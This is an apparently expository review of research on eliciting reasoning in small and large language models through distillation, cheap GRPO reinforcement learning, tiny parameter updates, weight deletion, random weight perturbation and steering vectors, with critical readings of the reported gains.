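*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, reports the results of fine-tuning instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters on R1 traces. As few as 29 traces were enough to recover substantial reasoning performance in the largest model. The two smaller models made small gains or got worse, even though their validation loss (loss on held-out traces) fell.

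To test whether having more weights to adjust explained the difference, the researchers also trained the 32-billion-parameter model with a rank-1 LoRA. This method trained roughly 10 million parameters, equal to 0.03% of the large model's weights and less than 1% of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's. Performance still improved substantially. What the large model had already learned seems to matter more than how many parameters the training could adjust. The paper concludes that general reasoning may already be partly latent in larger models.

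A model that has learned the layout of a trace but cannot yet use it would probably show a falling loss without better scores. Long traces can even make its answers worse. If a model makes an uncorrected mistake in 1% of its steps, it completes a 20-step solution without one 82% of the time, but a 200-step solution only 13% of the time. The extra steps help if the model uses them to find its errors, but otherwise they add more chances to make mistakes.

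Li and colleagues tested this with more data and different kinds of trace. They trained ten instruction-tuned models on solutions to the 7,500 training problems of MATH, the source of MATH-500. Each comparison used two teachers and kept only the problems both had solved. One compared long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an Alibaba reasoning model, with short ones from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Another compared traces from ordinary instruction-tuned models with 72 billion and 3 billion parameters. The scores below are averages over five mathematics tests.

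| Qwen2.5 student | Long traces | Short traces | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Short traces worked better for the three smallest students and long ones for the rest. Four Llama models followed the same pattern, with long traces becoming better somewhere between 3 and 8 billion parameters. The effect of the teacher's size is less clear. One AIME problem moves the five-test average by 0.7 points, so the gaps of 0.8 and 0.3 points for the 1.5B and 3B students are too small to mean much.

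Li and colleagues call this the small model learnability gap. They attribute it to the difference between the traces and what a small model would write itself, and suspect that limited knowledge of the subject is a key cause. The gap was much smaller for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, which is specialized for mathematics, than for the general model of the same size. The gap was generally larger for base models than for instruction-tuned ones.

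To remedy this, Li and colleagues mixed one part long traces with four parts short ones. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, this raised the average score to 45.9, compared with 40.3 for long traces alone and 43.4 for short ones. Mixing solutions from a large and a small teacher in the same proportion gave 45.8. On one problem they examined closely, the model trained on long traces repeated itself and failed to stop, the one trained on short traces got the answer wrong, and the one trained on the mixture tried an alternative and got it right. Answers averaged about 3,400 tokens after training on long traces, 600 after short traces and 1,200 after the mixture. The improvement over short traces may be slightly overstated, because the one-to-four ratio scored best of several ratios on the same five tests.

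These comparisons show that short traces are better than long ones for training a small model with this amount of data. Because they only compare kinds of training data, they don't show whether long traces made the model better or worse than it was before training.

### Hundreds of thousands of traces

Small models can learn from long traces if they get enough of them. The clearest case is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the starting model of the $9 experiment. Its high score on MATH-500 shows that a 1.5-billion-parameter model can use R1's style of reasoning. According to *The Trace Is the Teacher* (TheSequence, 2026), DeepSeek-AI filtered the model's roughly 800,000 training examples for correctness and readability. The model also had a good start because its base, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, had already trained on mathematical reasoning, including hard olympiad problems, according to the blog post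 *Is reasoning low rank*.

Even large models benefit from this much data. The 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek-AI trained on the same 800,000 samples scored 72.6% on AIME24, compared with 50.0% for *s1*. Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether 1,000 examples could match it.

Researchers at the Chinese company Sina Weibo have since trained small models to reason much better. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) reports 74.4% on AIME25 for VibeThinker-1.5B, which also started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.3% on AIME26 for its successor, averaged over 64 attempts per problem, compared with 41.0% for SmolLM3, another model with 3 billion parameters. In programming contests held in April and May 2026, 123 of VibeThinker-3B's 128 first submissions passed, so memorised test answers are unlikely to explain its ability.

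VibeThinker-3B started from the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, and its training had several stages.

1. Strong teacher models wrote several solutions to each of a large set of mathematics, programming and science questions. Xu and colleagues removed repetitive text, badly posed questions, wrong solutions and overlaps with the tests.
2. They trained the model on the whole set five times, and then twice more on a harder part of it. This part contained only traces of at least 5,000 tokens, on problems that VibeThinker-1.5B failed in at least three-quarters of its attempts.
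3. They applied reinforcement learning to mathematics, programming and science in turn, and collected correct solutions from the resulting models.
4. They trained a single model on those solutions, giving priority to ones it still predicted poorly, and finished with reinforcement learning on following instructions.

This result contradicts a strong reading of the learnability gap. The second stage contains the long, difficult traces that should suit a small model least, and training started from a base model, for which Li and colleagues found a larger gap. The broad first stage before the hard traces and the amount of training may both have helped.

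Training on this scale is hardly a small intervention, though Xu and colleagues describe their work as "eliciting and consolidating" reasoning. If DeepSeek-AI's 800,000 samples were as long as those in *s1*, they would contain nearly 4 billion tokens, compared with 4.7 million in *s1*. A set of that size can include many worked examples of most of the methods that school competitions require. VibeThinker's last SFT stage even favours solutions that the model predicts poorly, because it has more to learn from them. That is a sensible way to build a strong model, but a test of latent ability needs training that adds as little as possible.

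Some of the improvement may come from skills the model already had before it was trained on the traces. How the gain grows with the number of traces gives a clue to how much. In the *s1* experiments on a large model, 1,000 examples brought nearly all the improvement that 59,000 did, which looks like elicitation of existing skills. Small models have improved very little with a few dozen traces and a great deal with hundreds of thousands, which looks more like teaching. But the small-model evidence comes from different models and different traces, so this comparison is only suggestive. A better test would train one small model on 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 traces from the same source.

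Xu and colleagues interpret their results differently, proposing that reasoning on checkable problems compresses well into few parameters, while broad factual knowledge does not. VibeThinker-3B scored slightly higher than Google's Gemini 3 Pro on AIME26 but far lower on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with 70.2% against 91.9%. These scores fit their hypothesis, but they are little evidence of how much reasoning ability Qwen2.5-Coder-3B had before they trained it.

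### Why a few traces fail in small models

The simplest explanation is that the model lacks the ability. The LIMO result on Qwen1.5 and the smaller gap for the mathematics specialist both suggest that a model needs enough knowledge of the subject before traces can help it. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* raises a similar possibility for small reasoning models, which may lack information that more thinking can't recover. Alternatively, they may manage their effort badly, failing to detect when an approach isn't working. Learning to write "wait" at the right moment could help only with this second problem.

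Solving a competition problem in ten lines takes a different ability from sustaining a search over thousands of tokens and recovering from mistakes. A small model may have only the first ability, in which case training on long traces would make it attempt something it does badly and hide what it does well. In *Training-Free Prompt Selection*, reinforcement learning on a few dozen problems roughly doubled Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on competition mathematics, so much of the mathematics seems to have been within the model's reach already. A failure to learn from R1's long traces would not have shown this.

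Unsuitable traces are therefore a serious alternative explanation, and the advantage of short traces for students up to 3 billion parameters supports it. Difficulty may matter as well as length. *The Valley of Code Reasoning* (2025) reports that small models with little training data learned more from easier programming questions than from harder ones, while the correctness of the code in the traces made little difference. Ye and colleagues found that their large model learned more from harder problems. It scored 51.5% on AIME24 after training on 500 old AIME problems, 16 points more than after training on 500 easy ones. Advice about choosing traces for a large model may be wrong for a small one. The 29-trace experiment used R1's long traces for every model size, so its null result in small models could reflect either missing ability or unsuitable traces.

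The training settings could also be at fault. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues repeated their training with a maximum example length of 4,096 tokens instead of 32,768, which cut off 74% of the examples, often before the answer. The model then scored 30.0% on AIME24, compared with 50.0% at the longer length and a baseline of 26.7%. It also wrote about three times as many tokens per problem because it had seen fewer examples of how to finish. From that run alone, one would conclude that 1,000 traces do almost nothing, even for a large model.

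A model can also be trained too much or too little. Baral (2026) distilled R1 into a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and found severe overfitting in a 1,000-step run, with the lowest validation loss at step 200. Training on 29 traces with the batch size and five passes of *s1*, on the other hand, would update the weights about ten times. Li and colleagues trained their small students for two passes at a learning rate of 0.00001, whereas Xu and colleagues started at a rate five times as high and made seven passes, two of them on hard examples only. The 3- and 7-billion-parameter students in Li and colleagues' study had the same settings and still did better with different traces, so poor settings cannot fully explain the gap. They could still have exaggerated it, since traces unlike a model's own writing probably take more training to learn.

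Some of the failures may also have occurred because the models did not stop generating. Li and colleagues tested with greedy decoding, which encourages repetition in long answers and so puts models trained on long traces at a disadvantage. Models can still fail to stop after extensive distillation. *L0-Reasoning Bench* (2025), which tests how well models execute simple programs step by step, found that the 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation often failed to end its thinking within the token limit. On long programs it scored at most 3%, while the 14-billion-parameter version scored at least 60%.

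Of these explanations, small size by itself has the least support. Distilled models with 1.5 billion parameters reason at length, and *ThinkSLM* (Srivastava, Cao and Wang, 2025) found across 72 small models and 17 benchmarks that training methods and data quality, not only scale, strongly influence reasoning. The evidence does not yet distinguish the effects of missing knowledge from those of unsuitable traces, because no experiment here varies model size, trace type and number of traces together, with settings tuned for each. Reinforcement learning can avoid part of the problem because the model learns from solutions in its own style. *LIMR* (2025), which compares reinforcement learning with SFT, reports that reinforcement learning on well-chosen data can be particularly effective for smaller models when examples are scarce.

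## What can a few dollars of reinforcement learning do?

Several groups have reported large gains in small models from reinforcement learning that cost $7 to $42, and one group trained on a single problem. What we can infer about the starting model from these gains depends on what the training can reward.

### One step of GRPO

Nearly all of these experiments use GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. One step works as follows.

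1. The model writes a group of attempts at a problem, for example eight, at a temperature high enough for them to differ.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. Each attempt gets an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. Training makes every token of an attempt more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, in proportion to its size.

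Suppose two of the eight attempts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage rises to +2.65, so training reinforces rare successes most strongly.

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups (1 − 0.99⁸) contain at least one success. At a 20% success rate, 83% do. Cheap runs often use smaller groups to save computing time, and with four attempts per group, these figures fall to 4% and 59%.

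GRPO usually restrains training in two ways. It stops rewarding increases in an attempt's probability once that probability has risen by more than a set amount, often 20%, since the model wrote the attempt. It also penalizes moving away from the starting model, with the strength of the penalty set by β in Li and Liu's formula. This penalty is often tiny. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, set β to 0.001, compared with 0.2 and 0.05 in the worked examples above. With so small a penalty, the main limit is the need to sample a successful attempt.

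The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, and researchers often choose problems that the model can sometimes solve. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), for instance, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems with initial solve rates of 20% to 80%. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (Yan, Schwing and Wang, 2026) instead added 128 worked solutions to the training, because correct attempts at hard problems are rare. That may be a good way to train a model, but part of the resulting ability could come from the solutions rather than from the original model.

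### What the $9 bought

The best-known cheap result is *Tina*, in which Wang and colleagues raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's AIME24 score from 23.3% (7 problems) to 43.3% (13 problems). They trained a rank-32 LoRA on 7,000 mathematics problems, with four attempts at each and a limit of 3,584 tokens per answer. The reward weighted a correct answer twice as heavily as the required format. The MATH-500 score rose from 82.6% to 87.0%, and the average over six mathematics and science tests from 41.2% to 50.6%.

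The starting model had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's traces, so the $9 of training accounts for at most the rise from 41.2% to 50.6%. The scores of the other saved versions suggest that the real gain was smaller. Wang and colleagues tested the model every 50 steps and reported the version with the best average, at step 450. Across all 17 versions, the AIME24 score ranged from 20.0% to 46.7%, with a mean of 32.5%. At step 500, just after the best version, it was 20.0%, lower than before training.

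The six-test average is steadier. All 17 versions scored higher on it than the starting model, with a mean of 46.0%. A typical version therefore gained about five points, roughly half the published improvement. On MATH-500, the largest of the six tests, the mean was 84.1%, 1.5 points above the starting model.

Most of this improvement came very early. After 50 steps, which cost less than a dollar and covered about 400 problems, the six-test average was already 47.7%, and only two later versions scored higher. More data did not help. Wang and colleagues tried seven training sets, ranging from 1,390 to 93,700 problems, and the best version from each averaged between 48.2% and 50.6%. As in the *s1* experiments, the training seems to have elicited ability the model already had more than it taught new ability.

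Wang and colleagues suggest that the LoRA quickly learns the form of answer that earns reward and leaves the model's knowledge mostly intact. Their evidence is that the best versions tended to come just before the format reward and answer length became unstable. This explanation is reasonable, but they did not test it by training with the format reward alone.

Their 7,000 problems came from Dang and Ngo's *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs* (2025). Dang and Ngo had trained the same starting model for $42, adjusting all the weights on four GPUs for 24 hours, and produced three models called Open-RS. The highest AIME24 score was 46.7%, above the 44.6% they list for OpenAI's o1-preview, but the other two models scored 30.0%, close to the 28.8% they list for the starting model.

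Dang and Ngo's first training run used 18,615 problems, after a filter had removed those the starting model found trivial. Accuracy on AMC23, a set of 40 problems from an American competition easier than AIME, rose from 63% to 70% within 100 steps, then fell below 60% after step 200. By then the model had begun to write unreadable text and switch languages. In the second run, they mixed in easier problems, and accuracy on AMC23 reached 80% before it declined. They think the easier problems encouraged shorter reasoning. Another possible reason for the improvement is that a set without easy problems has more groups in which every attempt fails, and GRPO gets no accuracy signal from those groups.

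Other researchers could not reproduce most of these gains. When Wang and colleagues retested the model that had reportedly scored 80% on AMC23, it scored 62.5%, the same as the starting model in their tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement from Open-RS over the starting model. They tested models that other groups had trained from this starting model with reinforcement learning, and only DeepScaleR had robust gains across tests.

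DeepScaleR cost far more, at $4,500. Luo, Tan and colleagues trained it on about 40,000 problems for 3,800 GPU-hours and reported a rise from 28.8% to 43.1% on AIME24. Longer training can raise the score further. *JustRL* (2025) reached 52.6% from the same starting model after 4,380 steps. A few dollars of training may well elicit some reasoning ability from a distilled model, but the evidence for a large gain at that price is much weaker than the best AIME24 scores suggest.

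### Training on one problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how few problems reinforcement learning needs. They started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model that had not been through DeepSeek's distillation. Training it on one problem raised its MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score they got by training on 1,209 problems.

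In one of the training problems, the model had to calculate the wind's speed from its pressure on a sail. The last step is to find the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7, although the answer key gives 12.8. Before training, the model answered 12.7 in 58% of its attempts and 12.8 in 6%, so it could already do the algebra. Training with 12.7 as the correct answer gave almost the same result as training with 12.8. It seems unlikely that this problem taught the model the geometry and number theory on which it also improved.

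The team chose the problem by first training the model on all 1,209 problems and ranking them by how much the model's accuracy on each varied during training, so the method costs more than it sounds. But most of the other problems they tried, including some near the bottom of the ranking, also produced gains of about 30 points or more, so the choice was not critical. Two problems produced much smaller gains, of 18 and 9 points. The first had a wrong answer in the key, and the second was so hard that the model almost never earned a reward, which left GRPO with little signal to learn from.

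Even those two problems produced some gain, which suggests that part of the improvement does not depend on correct answers. To test this, Wang, Yang and colleagues trained the model with a reward for any answer the marking program could read, right or wrong. In a separate test without any training, they put the sail problem and the model's own solution to it in the prompt. The table shows the results, with the average over six mathematics tests in the last column.

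| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH-500 | Six-test average |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| Sail problem and solution in the prompt | 59.0 | 25.5 |
| Sail problem, reward for a readable answer | 65.4 | 29.2 |
| Sail problem, reward for a correct answer | 72.8 | 35.0 |
| 1,209 problems, reward for a correct answer | 73.6 | 35.9 |

Rewarding readable answers alone produced 29.4 of the 36.8 points (80%) gained on MATH-500 with the sail problem, and two-thirds of the gain on the six-test average.

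The starting model lost few points for leaving correct answers outside the required box. When the team had a larger model look for a correct answer anywhere in the text, the starting model scored 35.8%, practically the same as before. About 40% of its responses ended in repetition, which may have kept it from reaching an answer. "Formatting" here therefore includes learning to finish a solution, which is more useful than learning where to write the answer but still much less than learning mathematics.

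The format reward did not account for the remaining gains of 7.4 points on MATH-500 and 5.8 points on the six-test average. When the team trained the model on only the cube root from the sail problem, the six-test average was 30.0%, barely better than with the format reward. The remaining gain seems to require practice on a problem with several steps, though these can be steps the model can already do. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning makes existing skills more reliable.

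The same distinction applies to *Training-Free Prompt Selection*. Its scores of 67% to 70% after training on 56 problems are only a few points higher than the format reward achieved with one problem. Much of the gain from training could also come from the model learning to finish its answers.

Results on other models support this interpretation. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already trained to answer requests, rose only from 73.4% to 74.6% on MATH-500 with the sail problem. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which rarely repeated itself, rose from 40.8% to 45.8%. The general-purpose base model Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 3.2% to 43.6%, but training on 16 problems took it to 53.0% and the full set to 57.2%, so this model needed more than one problem to get the full gain.

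Training on one problem takes little data but a lot of computation. Each step used 128 copies of the problem and eight attempts at each copy, or 1,024 attempts. With the sail problem, the model's accuracy in training was close to 100% before step 100, but its average test score kept rising slowly until step 1,540. By then it had made almost 1.6 million attempts, more than 100 times as many as the best *Tina* model. The authors say their method doesn't save computation and may need more.

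### Five models, one GPU, 24 hours

Most of these experiments used one starting model or a few closely related ones, but *Plasticity vs. Rigidity* (Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti, 2026) compared five models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Each training run used the 7,000 Open-RS problems and one GPU for at most 24 hours, and cost about $7. The model made eight attempts at each problem, each up to 3,584 tokens long. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and using the required format earned 0.2. The researchers trained every model with LoRA at ranks 8, 64 and 256, and tested it on MATH-500 during training.

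DeepScaleR and two general instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, all improved on MATH-500. Khan and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and DeepScaleR gained most at rank 256. The gains were moderate. All the plotted scores lie between roughly 48% and 56% for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and between roughly 22% and 32% for Llama.

Two models with more specialised training did worse. Qwen3-0.6B mostly stagnated at low ranks and collapsed at higher ones. Khan and colleagues describe a "sharp performance crash" for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at rank 256, but its plotted scores stay between roughly 65% and 69%, so it lost a few points at most. Those scores are far above the 36.0% that the one-example study measured for the same model before training. The model apparently needed little help finishing its answers in this set-up, so the easiest gain was no longer available.

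From these results, Khan and colleagues conclude that cheap reinforcement learning works best on generalists, and that its noisy updates damage models already specialised in mathematics. DeepScaleR does not fit this pattern well, because it improved the most despite having had more reinforcement learning on mathematics than any of the other models. The failures at rank 256 may also have another cause. *Structure Over Scale*, an ICML 2026 paper, found that raising the LoRA rank beyond a threshold could make GRPO training collapse at moderate batch sizes. Khan and colleagues ran one random seed for each setting and used the same learning rate throughout, and they acknowledge that a lower learning rate might have prevented some of the failures.

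After training, they tested the models on AIME24, AIME25 and AMC23, and reported pass@1, pass@8 and pass@16 for each. The results for Llama and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct are very strange. Of their 18 pairs of scores from before and after training, 15 are identical to the last printed digit and the other three differ by 0.1 points. For example, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's pass@1 on AMC23 was 24.2% both times.

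Scores based on random sampling should vary more than this even without any training between tests. With 16 attempts per problem, two runs of the same model on AMC23 would typically differ by about a point. Training had also changed these models. Llama's answers in training had grown from about 700 tokens to over 1,200, and at rank 256 its entropy, a measure of how varied its token choices are, had fallen by 92.5%. Khan and colleagues describe the scores as stagnant and suggest that these models needed longer training. But scores this similar are not good evidence that training had no effect on the harder tests, and they cannot show a benefit either.

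DeepScaleR's AIME24 score rose from 28.9% to 40.0%, which the abstract presents as the study's best result. The table compares that score with scores other researchers measured.

| Model and tester | AIME24 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR's own starting model, Luo and colleagues | 28.8 | 62.9 |
| DeepScaleR, Luo and colleagues | 43.1 | 73.6 |
| DeepScaleR, Wang and colleagues (*Tina*) | 36.7 | 77.5 |
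| DeepScaleR before the $7 of training, Khan and colleagues | 28.9 | 58.8 |
| DeepScaleR after the $7 of training, Khan and colleagues | 40.0 | 79.2 |

On AIME24, Khan and colleagues' baseline for DeepScaleR is 14 points below the score its makers published, and almost equal to the score they published for the model they built it from. After $7 of extra training, the model scored 11 points above that baseline but still three points below the makers' figure for DeepScaleR. The gain therefore does not show that the training made DeepScaleR better than it was at release. On AMC23, its score after training is higher than both earlier measurements, though by less than two points in one case.

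The study's MATH-500 curves suggest that a day of reinforcement learning on one GPU can moderately improve some small instruction-tuned models on school competition problems, though the result depends on the model and the LoRA rank. The study used only one seed per setting, so it cannot establish that specialised models are inherently harder to improve.

Khan and colleagues also propose using the gap between pass@1 and pass@16 to predict whether GRPO will work, since a large gap means that the model sometimes solves problems it usually fails. This makes sense given how GRPO learns, but their results show that a large gap is not enough. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had one of the largest gaps in the study on AMC23, with a pass@1 of 22.2% and a pass@16 of 72.5% before training, but its pass@1 fell to 18.9% after training.

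### A smaller model with a search tool

Most results of this kind come from models with at least 1.5 billion parameters. In September 2026, Jayadas and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-0.8B with GRPO on questions that require a series of facts rather than mathematics. The model could search Wikipedia, read the results and search again before answering. Previous attempts to teach models of this size to search had needed distillation from a larger model.

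Each run cost between $120 and $140, more than the mathematics experiments but still affordable for an individual. Jayadas and colleagues trained on one set of questions and tested on seven, six of which were not used in training. The best run raised the share of answers that exactly matched the reference from 9.2% to 35.2%, averaged over the seven tests. The researchers had no separate validation set and used these same tests to choose the best version of the model, so the 35.2% is probably somewhat optimistic. But the tests contain 51,713 questions, so luck affects the result much less than it would a score on 30 AIME problems.

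The experiment also shows how much the choice of reward matters for a weak model. Jayadas and colleagues compared three rewards, with three random seeds for each. One gave credit only for an exact match. The other two gave partial credit for words shared with the reference answer, and one of these also gave a little credit for a valid format when the answer shared no words with the reference. After the same amount of training, the exact-match reward did worst with every seed, even when the models were scored by exact match.

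GRPO's zero-signal problem is a likely explanation. Suppose the reference answer is "President Barack Obama" and one of five attempts answers "Barack Obama", while the rest name someone else. An exact-match reward gives all five a zero, so the model learns nothing from them. With partial credit, the near miss scores 0.8 and the others score 0, so the near miss has an advantage of +2 and each of the others has −0.5. The same model can therefore seem unable to learn a task under one reward and improve steadily under another, so a failure with the exact-match reward would not have shown that Qwen3.5-0.8B lacked the ability.

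The gain is harder to classify as elicitation or creation. The search tool supplied facts the model may not have known, so the higher score does not mean those facts were in its weights. The training improved the model's use of the tool, and the model had already been through post-training that Alibaba has not fully documented. Some of the ability was certainly within reach before reinforcement learning. When Jayadas and colleagues prepared the baseline, replacing a long set of instructions with a short message multiplied the model's exact-match score by 6.6, and choosing the best of 12 wordings multiplied it by about another 1.7. Together, these prompt changes multiplied the score by about 11, while the best training run multiplied it by 3.8.

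## How little of the model has to change, and what does that prove?

Most of the cheap LoRA runs still trained millions of parameters. Other researchers have shrunk the update to see when the gain disappears, and some of it remains with only 13 trained parameters. An update that small can store hardly any new mathematics, so the remaining gain looks like better evidence of latent ability than a low price or a small training set.

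*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, measured how much of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one could be recovered by training only a few randomly chosen parameters. If a pretrained model scores 40% and full fine-tuning takes it to 80%, an update that takes it to 60% has recovered half the gap. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. Plotted against the logarithm of the number of parameters, the results fitted a logistic (S-shaped) curve across several kinds of task, model sizes and model families. For example, if 100 parameters recover 50% and 10,000 recover 95%, such a curve predicts that 1,000 will recover about 81%. The paper treats these counts as upper limits, since fewer parameters might be enough if they were chosen better.

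### Thirteen numbers

An ordinary LoRA cannot be very small because its two matrices have to match the dimensions of the weight matrix. Even a rank-1 LoRA on Qwen2.5-7B has about 2.5 million parameters, according to *How Low Can You Go* (2026). *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* avoids this limit with TinyLoRA, which reuses structure already in the model.

1. It breaks each weight matrix down into directions ordered by strength (a singular value decomposition) and takes the two strongest, which stay frozen.
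2. It adds a change that mixes these two directions, controlled by a 2 × 2 matrix R.
3. It builds R from fixed random matrices, each multiplied by a trained number: R = v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …
4. It uses the same trained numbers in many parts of the model.

Training adjusts only the v's, and if the whole model shares one of them, the update is a single number.

Training 13 parameters with GRPO on the GSM8K training problems raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's GSM8K score to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. The paper gives the score before this training as 76%, so training 13 parameters added 15 points. However, the paper's table of results on several math tests lists the starting score as 88.2%, a figure from another group's tests. Against that baseline, the gain was about three points.

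The same paper also reports results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, trained on 8,523 harder problems. The last column below gives the share of the gap recovered on the six-test average.

| Trained parameters | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Six-test average | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0 | 55.0 | 32.7 | 0% |
| 16 | 80.9 | 64.0 | 37.1 | 29% |
| 63 | 85.3 | 64.1 | 39.9 | 47% |
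| 252 | 85.4 | 66.4 | 45.0 | 80% |
| 504 | 86.1 | 66.6 | 46.1 | 88% |
| 129,024 | 86.7 | 67.8 | 46.9 | 93% |
| All 3.1 billion | 87.0 | 69.0 | 48.0 | 100% |

At 16 bits each, 504 numbers take up about a kilobyte. The first and last rows come from the other group's tests, so differences in testing may explain some of the gap.

Very small updates work less well on small models. Training 13 parameters of the 7-billion-parameter model recovered 66% of the gap on the same six tests, more than twice the share recovered by training 16 parameters of the smaller model. Qwen models also generally needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models for the same performance. With 100 trained parameters, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct averaged 74% on GSM8K, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached 60%.

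The training method also makes a large difference. With an update of 13 numbers, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 83% on GSM8K after SFT and 91% after GRPO. The paper's explanation is that SFT trains the model to reproduce hundreds of tokens per example, many of which reflect just one way of wording the solution, and a tiny update can't store that much information. In GRPO, the only outside information is the reward, which carries at most one bit per attempt. This explanation is a hypothesis, but the comparison does show that the smallest successful update depends on the training method as well as on what the model has already learned.

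### Deleting weights

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training*, improved models only by setting some of their existing weights to zero. Their method, Deletion Tuning, works on one matrix in each of the model's blocks, the gate projection, which controls how strongly other signals in the block pass through. Each weight in that matrix gets a trainable score. At the end of training, weights with positive scores keep their original values and the others become zero. In the six GRPO runs below, the method deleted fewer than 0.05% of all the model's weights.

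| Starting model | Test | Before | Deletion Tuning | Full fine-tuning | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | GSM8K | 1.2 | 54.4 | 60.5 | 90% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | GSM8K | 53.5 | 81.5 | 82.5 | 97% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 60.3 | 83.6 | 83.2 | 101% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Six maths tests | 10.4 | 17.6 | 19.0 | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Six maths tests | 37.7 | 42.0 | 44.4 | 64% |
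| Qwen2.5-7B | Six maths tests | 40.2 | 52.3 | 51.9 | 104% |

Deletion matched full fine-tuning in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters but fell short in every smaller model. Lu and colleagues report that the smaller models recovered 90% to 99% of full fine-tuning's accuracy, but that figure includes accuracy the models already had before deletion. In Qwen2.5-3B, deletion produced only 64% of the accuracy gain that full fine-tuning did.

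Deleting a few weights helps little unless training selects which ones. When Lu and colleagues used a standard pruning rule to delete the weights it ranked least important, without training, no model gained more than 2.4 points.

The smallest Llama model gained 53 points, which is the largest gain in the table and the hardest to attribute to better arithmetic. Before training, it scored 1.2% on primary-school problems, which is very odd for a model that stayed above 20% on competition problems throughout Khan and colleagues' single-GPU runs. It probably failed to finish its answers or to give them in a form the marking program accepted.

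### Random changes to every weight

RandOpt, the method in Gan and Isola's *Neural Thickets* (2026), involves no training in the usual sense. It makes 5,000 copies of a model, adds a little random noise to all the weights of each copy, and tests the copies on 200 training problems. The best 50 then answer each test question by majority vote. Voting helps even when the weights are unchanged, so the table includes the original model with voting. The table shows GSM8K scores for instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models.

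| Size | Starting model | With voting | RandOpt | GRPO, one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 39.9 | 41.0 | 54.1 | 48.4 |
| 1.5B | 58.8 | 69.1 | 76.4 | 72.1 |
| 3B | 79.8 | 82.5 | 87.1 | 83.2 |

Voting accounts for more than half of the gain at 1.5 billion parameters but very little of it at 0.5 billion. Gan and Isola also trained a single 1.5-billion-parameter model on answers from the best 50 copies. It scored 74.9%, so one set of weights can hold most of the improvement.

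They conclude that a large pretrained model is surrounded by a "thicket" of slightly different models, many of them better at a given task, while such improvements are rare around a small model. The share of random changes that left the GSM8K score at least as high as before rose from 0% at 0.5 billion parameters to 64% at 32 billion. RandOpt still helped the smallest Qwen model, with 5,000 tries and less noise than in the paper's main measurements of these shares. It did nothing for networks without pretraining, whose scores stayed near zero at every size. This control shows that selection alone doesn't supply the ability.

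### Steering a base model

A steering vector changes none of the model's weights. It is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the model's internal activations while it generates text, to push it towards a particular behaviour. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used these vectors to make base models reason more like the thinking models trained from them.

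They collected sentences from a reasoning model's solutions and used a small network to sort them into 5 to 15 categories based on the model's activations. These categories correspond to steps such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they trained one vector that made the base model more likely to produce the reasoning model's next token when added about 37% of the way through the base model's layers.

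At each step of a test problem, both models predict the next token from the text so far. If they agree, the system outputs that token. If they disagree, the system uses the reasoning model's activations to determine the category, then adds that category's vector to the base model's activations at a strength set by a small trained network. The base model then generates the token.

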